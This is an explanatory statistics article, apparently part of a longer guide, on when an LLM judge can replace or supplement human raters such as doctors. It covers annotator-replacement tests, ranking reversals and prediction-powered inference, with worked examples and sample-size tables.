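If a proxy passes the check, the evaluator can use it for the kind of decision tested, on items like those in the sample. Suppose doctors rate the lowest-scoring fifth of replies as much less safe than the others. The company can then reasonably send low-scoring replies to a person for review. But it can't conclude from this that a new chatbot with a higher average score is safer, because the judge may be biased towards the new chatbot's style.

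The check can test for that bias if the company draws replies from both the old and the new chatbot in every part and compares the doctors' ratings of replies with about the same score. If the judge has no such bias, the two versions' ratings should be about equal. In the earlier example of a judge that rewards length, the new version's replies were worse by 0.75 at any given score, so a large enough sample of doctors' ratings would reveal the problem. This is a less expensive version of the criterion that Prentice proposed for surrogate endpoints, with doctors' ratings in place of patients' outcomes.

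Passing an annotator check for one purpose also doesn't validate a score for another. People's choices agreed with the typicality scores that Carlini and colleagues tested, but the most typical images were not the best ones for training a model. For handwritten digits, a model trained on only the 5,000 *least* typical images reached nearly 99% accuracy, and no other slice of 5,000 did better. For the photographs, the best slice began at the 60th percentile of typicality, and the model reached 77%. The evaluators' judgments would have been little help in choosing training images, because nobody had asked them which images a model could learn from.

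A passed check is no longer valid once the items or the proxy change. The company should repeat the check if it releases a very different chatbot, changes the LLM judge's model or prompt, or trains a chatbot on the judge's scores. Schmidt and colleagues advise using other labels to test any model trained on their metric's scores.

Repeating the check is practical if it takes as little time as the one by Caplan and colleagues. It helps to include some replies from the previous check each time. If the doctors rate those replies differently than before, their standards have changed, and the company should account for that before it blames the judge.

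Even when a metric passes an annotator check perfectly, the check does not measure user outcomes, because annotators judge each item without using the system for anything. For example, questions in the HotpotQA dataset need two facts, often from two different documents. In the study of rerankers, Schmidt and colleagues had both the LLM judge and the annotators grade every document on its own, so a second document about the first fact could get a higher grade than the only document with the missing fact. The metric and the annotators could agree completely about such a list, and a person who read only the top documents would still be unable to answer the question.

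Doctors who rate a health chatbot's replies one at a time can't see such problems either. If the company has already run a user study, it can sort the study's conversations by the judge's score and compare the patients' decisions across score ranges. This would at least show whether high-scoring conversations tend to end in better decisions, although easy cases could produce the same pattern.

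## How many human judgements are needed, and how to combine them with a proxy

Suppose the company behind the health chatbot has a few hundred replies that doctors have rated and tens of thousands that only its LLM judge has scored. It can use the doctors' ratings to decide whether the judge can replace them, or it can keep both and use the ratings to correct the judge's scores. There are statistical methods for each option, and the company can also use them to work out how many ratings it needs.

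### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A κ of 0.6 between the judge and the doctors doesn't settle whether the judge can replace them, because doctors disagree with one another too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this decision into a statistical test, the *alt-test*. It compares the judge with each doctor in turn and uses the remaining doctors as the standard:

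1. At least three doctors label a random sample of replies as safe or unsafe, and the judge labels the same replies.
2. The company sets one doctor aside. For each reply, it calculates how many of the other doctors' labels the judge matches, and how many the doctor set aside matches.
3. It counts how often the judge does at least as well as this doctor, and how often the doctor does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
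4. It tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the doctor's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. It does the same for every other doctor and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the doctors.

The allowance exists because a model costs much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough labels, a judge can pass even if a doctor beats it on 25% of replies and it beats the doctor on only 10%, so passing doesn't mean the judge is as good as a doctor. The allowance is largest for comparisons with experts, who often do the work where mistakes matter most. A company that wants to catch dangerous advice should probably choose a smaller allowance.

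A smaller allowance ε requires more labels. Suppose the judge and a doctor are equally good, and each beats the other on 15% of replies. Before the correction for several tests, the judge needs about 46 replies for an 80% chance of winning the comparison at ε = 0.2, and about 185 at ε = 0.1. Experiments by Calderon and colleagues gave roughly similar figures. Models that could pass usually needed fewer than 100 items at ε = 0.2 and 100 to 150 at ε = 0.1.

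They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and the results depended heavily on the question. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. On ratings of summaries, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed after seeing four examples. The company should therefore test its judge separately on each question it wants answered.

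### Swapping one label on a panel

The alt-test runs a separate comparison for each annotator, so every annotator has to label a fair number of items. Crowdworkers often label only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels for each item, but it doesn't matter who gave them:

1. Draw items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample.
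2. Draw three human labels for each item. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Measure the agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as κ does but works for more than two raters.
5. Subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's and add an allowance.
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the repeats.

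By default, the rule allows a mixed panel to disagree up to 10% more than the human panel. If the human panel's agreement is 0.6, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56, but if the human panel's is 0.9, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89. Because two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, the rule lets the model disagree with people roughly 15% more often than they disagree with one another.

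Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models.

They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. For models that passed with 300 items, the typical minimum was about 111 items. So about 100 items are often enough to confirm that a model is good, but a model that fails with 100 might still pass with more. In one dataset of photographs that also had known correct labels, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

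The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The safety researchers who judged research proposals for TASTE fell below this threshold before their discussions, agreeing on 53% of pairs, a κ of only about 0.06.

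A model can also pass the test by matching the majority's labels, even if it doesn't match those of a smaller group with a different view. If the company cares about both groups, it can run the test separately for each, as long as each group supplies enough labels.

### Why a judge that passes can still pick the wrong chatbot

Both tests check individual labels, so they can miss a bias that favours one chatbot. A judge could pass by making no more mistakes than a doctor, even if every mistake was to label an unsafe reply from chatbot B as safe.

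Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks two chatbots against its own answers. Both chatbots get those 80 right. On the other 20, chatbot A is right 5 times and chatbot B 15 times, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Because the judge's own answers to those 20 are wrong, it marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, giving A 95 and B 85.

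A judge that agrees with the doctors on 90% of each chatbot's replies can still rank the two chatbots in the wrong order, because it can overrate or underrate either one by up to 10 percentage points. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the chatbots' true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) bases the estimate on the doctors' ratings and uses the judge only to make that estimate more precise. Gao and colleagues adapted it to compare two translation systems, and the same method works for comparing two chatbots.

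The company puts the same questions to both chatbots. Doctors rate both replies to L of the questions, and the judge scores the replies to these and to U further questions. For each question, D is the rating of B's reply minus the rating of A's reply, and M is the same difference in the judge's scores. PPI then estimates how much better B is as

estimate = λ × (average M on unrated questions) + average of (D − λ × M) on rated questions

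The first term is the judge's verdict on the questions that no doctor rated, multiplied by a weight λ. The second term measures how far the doctors' ratings depart from the weighted scores, and so corrects the first. With λ = 0 the company ignores the judge. It is easier to see why the method works after rearranging the terms:

estimate = average D + λ × (average M on unrated questions − average M on rated questions)

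If the company chose the rated questions at random, M has the same expected average in both groups, however biased the judge is. The bracket is therefore zero on average for any fixed λ, and the estimate has the same expected value as the doctors' ratings alone.

For example, suppose the judge gives B an extra 0.2 points for long replies and doctors would on average rate the two chatbots equally. On 300 rated questions, the doctors happen to prefer B by 0.05. The judge's scores favour B by 0.26 on those questions and by 0.20 on 10,000 others. This suggests that the rated questions were slightly lucky for B. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is

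0.05 + 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.26) = 0.014

which is closer to the truth than the ratings alone. The judge's bias of 0.2 is in both of its averages and cancels.

The most precise estimate comes from

λ = Cov(D, M) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(M))

If D and M vary by the same amount and there are many unrated questions, λ is approximately equal to r, the correlation between D and M. The scores and ratings don't need to be on the same scale, since λ adjusts for the difference. Even a metric that tends to give higher scores to worse replies can help, because λ is then negative.

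### How many ratings a metric saves

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(D) / L) × (1 − r² × U / (L + U))

If U is much larger than L, the second factor is about 1 − r², so the number of ratings the company needs for the same precision falls by a fraction of about r². The table shows the effect for 300 rated questions.

| Correlation between D and M | Equivalent number of rated questions without the judge | Ratings saved |
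|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 330 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 469 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1,579 | 81% |

With 300 unrated questions, a correlation of 0.6 saves 18%. Having the judge score more questions can increase the saving, but at this correlation it cannot exceed 36%. Noise in the ratings also limits the saving. If half the variation in D comes from doctors' random errors, even a perfect metric saves at most 50%.

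Gao and colleagues measured these savings on six datasets from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), each with 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 metrics. For each dataset, the table shows the metric that saved the most and how well its average scores for the systems correlated with people's. It also shows the saving from BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation.

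| Dataset | Saving, best metric | Its correlation across systems | Saving, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 0.94 | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 0.95 | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.94 | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 0.99 | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 0.92 | 4.3% |

These savings are modest even though the metrics rank systems very well. A good ranking needs only accurate averages, but PPI depends on how well a metric predicts the difference in quality between two translations of the same sentence. That difference is harder to predict than the quality of one translation. A difficult sentence lowers both the metric score and the human rating of every translation. This shared effect raises the correlation between scores and ratings within one system, but it cancels when the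 company subtracts one system's results from the other's.

A metric with a system-level correlation above 0.9 can still be wrong about a particular pair of systems, and its scores don't show when this happens. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. Only about 30% of the intervals contained the difference that human ratings showed on the full dataset. When they combined the same scores with human ratings through prediction-powered inference (PPI), close to 95% of the intervals contained it, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

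Using the same source texts for both systems often saves more ratings than any metric does. With ratings alone, using different texts raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, and the number of ratings needed rises in proportion. Giving up the best metric would require only 10% to 23% more ratings. The company should make sure that both chatbots answer the same questions before it spends money on a better judge.

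### The limit when the judge is no better than the chatbot

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any such correction can help. It applies when each reply is simply right or wrong, the rated replies are a random sample, and the method has to be unbiased without modelling how the scores depend on the question. If the judge's labels are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot's replies, r² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best double the effective number of human ratings, however many replies it scores.

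For example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and the judge mislabels 10% of all replies. In the best case, it flags every unsafe reply and wrongly flags an equal number of safe ones, so half of its warnings are false. Then r² is 0.44, and 300 human ratings combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as 540 human ratings alone. If the judge instead misses half of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags as many safe ones as it misses, r² is only 0.20, and the 300 ratings are equivalent to about 374. A program that labels every reply "safe" would also be wrong 10% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

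Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, using leading models of 2024. When the judge gave right-or-wrong labels, the possible gain was less than a doubling, and often far less, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old now, but the proof depends on whether the judge is better at judging than the chatbot is at its task, not on which models a company uses.

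A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot can exceed this limit, making the human ratings worth up to four times as many. This is realistic for a company that runs a small, cheap chatbot and judges it with one of the best models available. It is also possible when judging is much easier than answering, for example when the judge only has to check whether a reply mentions calling an ambulance. The same limit applies to people who stand in for experts, so crowdworkers who judge medical safety less accurately than the chatbot answers can't reduce the number of doctors' ratings needed by more than half.

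### Planning the number of ratings

The company should first decide how small a difference between the chatbots it needs to detect. The table shows how many questions doctors must rate for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers hold if D has a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge scores many more replies than the doctors do.

| True difference in points | Doctors alone | With a judge, r = 0.3 | With a judge, r = 0.6 |
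|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 179 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 714 | 502 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 2,857 | 2,009 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of human ratings needed, and a judge with a correlation of 0.6 makes up for only part of that. A pilot can supply the standard deviation, but it must be large to estimate the correlation precisely. If 50 questions give a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the judge might reduce the number of human ratings needed by anywhere from almost nothing to 28%.

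To estimate an average difference, the company should usually have one doctor rate both replies to each question and spend the rest of its budget on more questions. If questions and doctors' random errors each contribute half of the variance in D, using 600 questions with one doctor each gives an estimated average with half the variance of one from 200 questions with three doctors each. The annotator tests instead need at least three labels per item, because they measure how well people agree.

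### Where these methods go wrong

A common mistake is to tune and test a judge on the same labels. Suppose the company adjusts its judge's prompt until the judge matches the doctors on all 300 rated questions. PPI then makes no correction, because the judge has no errors on those questions, and its errors on the other 10,000 remain in the estimate. The company should tune the judge on one set of ratings and keep another for the correction.

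Annotator tests have a similar weakness. The number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when Omar and colleagues accepted a pass under any of up to five prompting methods. Better prompts probably explain part of the increase, but a model that gets several tries is also more likely to pass by luck.

Choosing λ from the rated items can produce too many false positives when there are few of them. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 rated items and no real difference between the systems, the standard PPI test wrongly found a difference up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A *permutation test* stayed close to 5%. It randomly reverses the sign of each item's differences many times, recalculates λ each time, and checks how unusual the actual result is. This test is safer for small samples, although it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

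PPI also fails if the rated questions are unlike the rest. Suppose the judge overrates chatbot B by 0.1 points on common complaints and by 0.5 on questions about children's medicines. If doctors rate only common complaints, PPI will subtract 0.1 everywhere. If a company deliberately sends its doctors more low-scoring replies, it has to weight the ratings to correct for this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. One version accounts for differences in the judge's accuracy across kinds of output, which can otherwise make the results biased or unstable.

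Having too few annotators is easy to overlook because the number of ratings can still be large. Suppose doctors differ in how much they like B's style, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If three doctors share the work, differences in taste alone give the estimate a standard error of 0.2/√3, or about 0.12, however many questions they rate. With 300 questions, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.06. With 20 doctors, the part due to taste falls to about 0.04. Gao and colleagues didn't include disagreement between annotators in their model, so their intervals don't cover this uncertainty.

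PPI's estimate is unbiased only relative to the human labels. If raters miss factual errors, as the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues did, the estimate won't account for them either. Even careful ratings by doctors may not reflect user outcomes.

The company can apply PPI to user outcomes instead, with real patients' decisions in place of the ratings and simulated patients in place of the judge. This will probably reduce the number of real patients needed only slightly, because one person's decision is hard to predict. Suppose 44% of patients choose the right course of action on average, and this rate varies between medical cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even a simulation that predicted the exact rate for every case would have a correlation of only 0.40 with individual patients' decisions, and the company would need to recruit 16% fewer patients.
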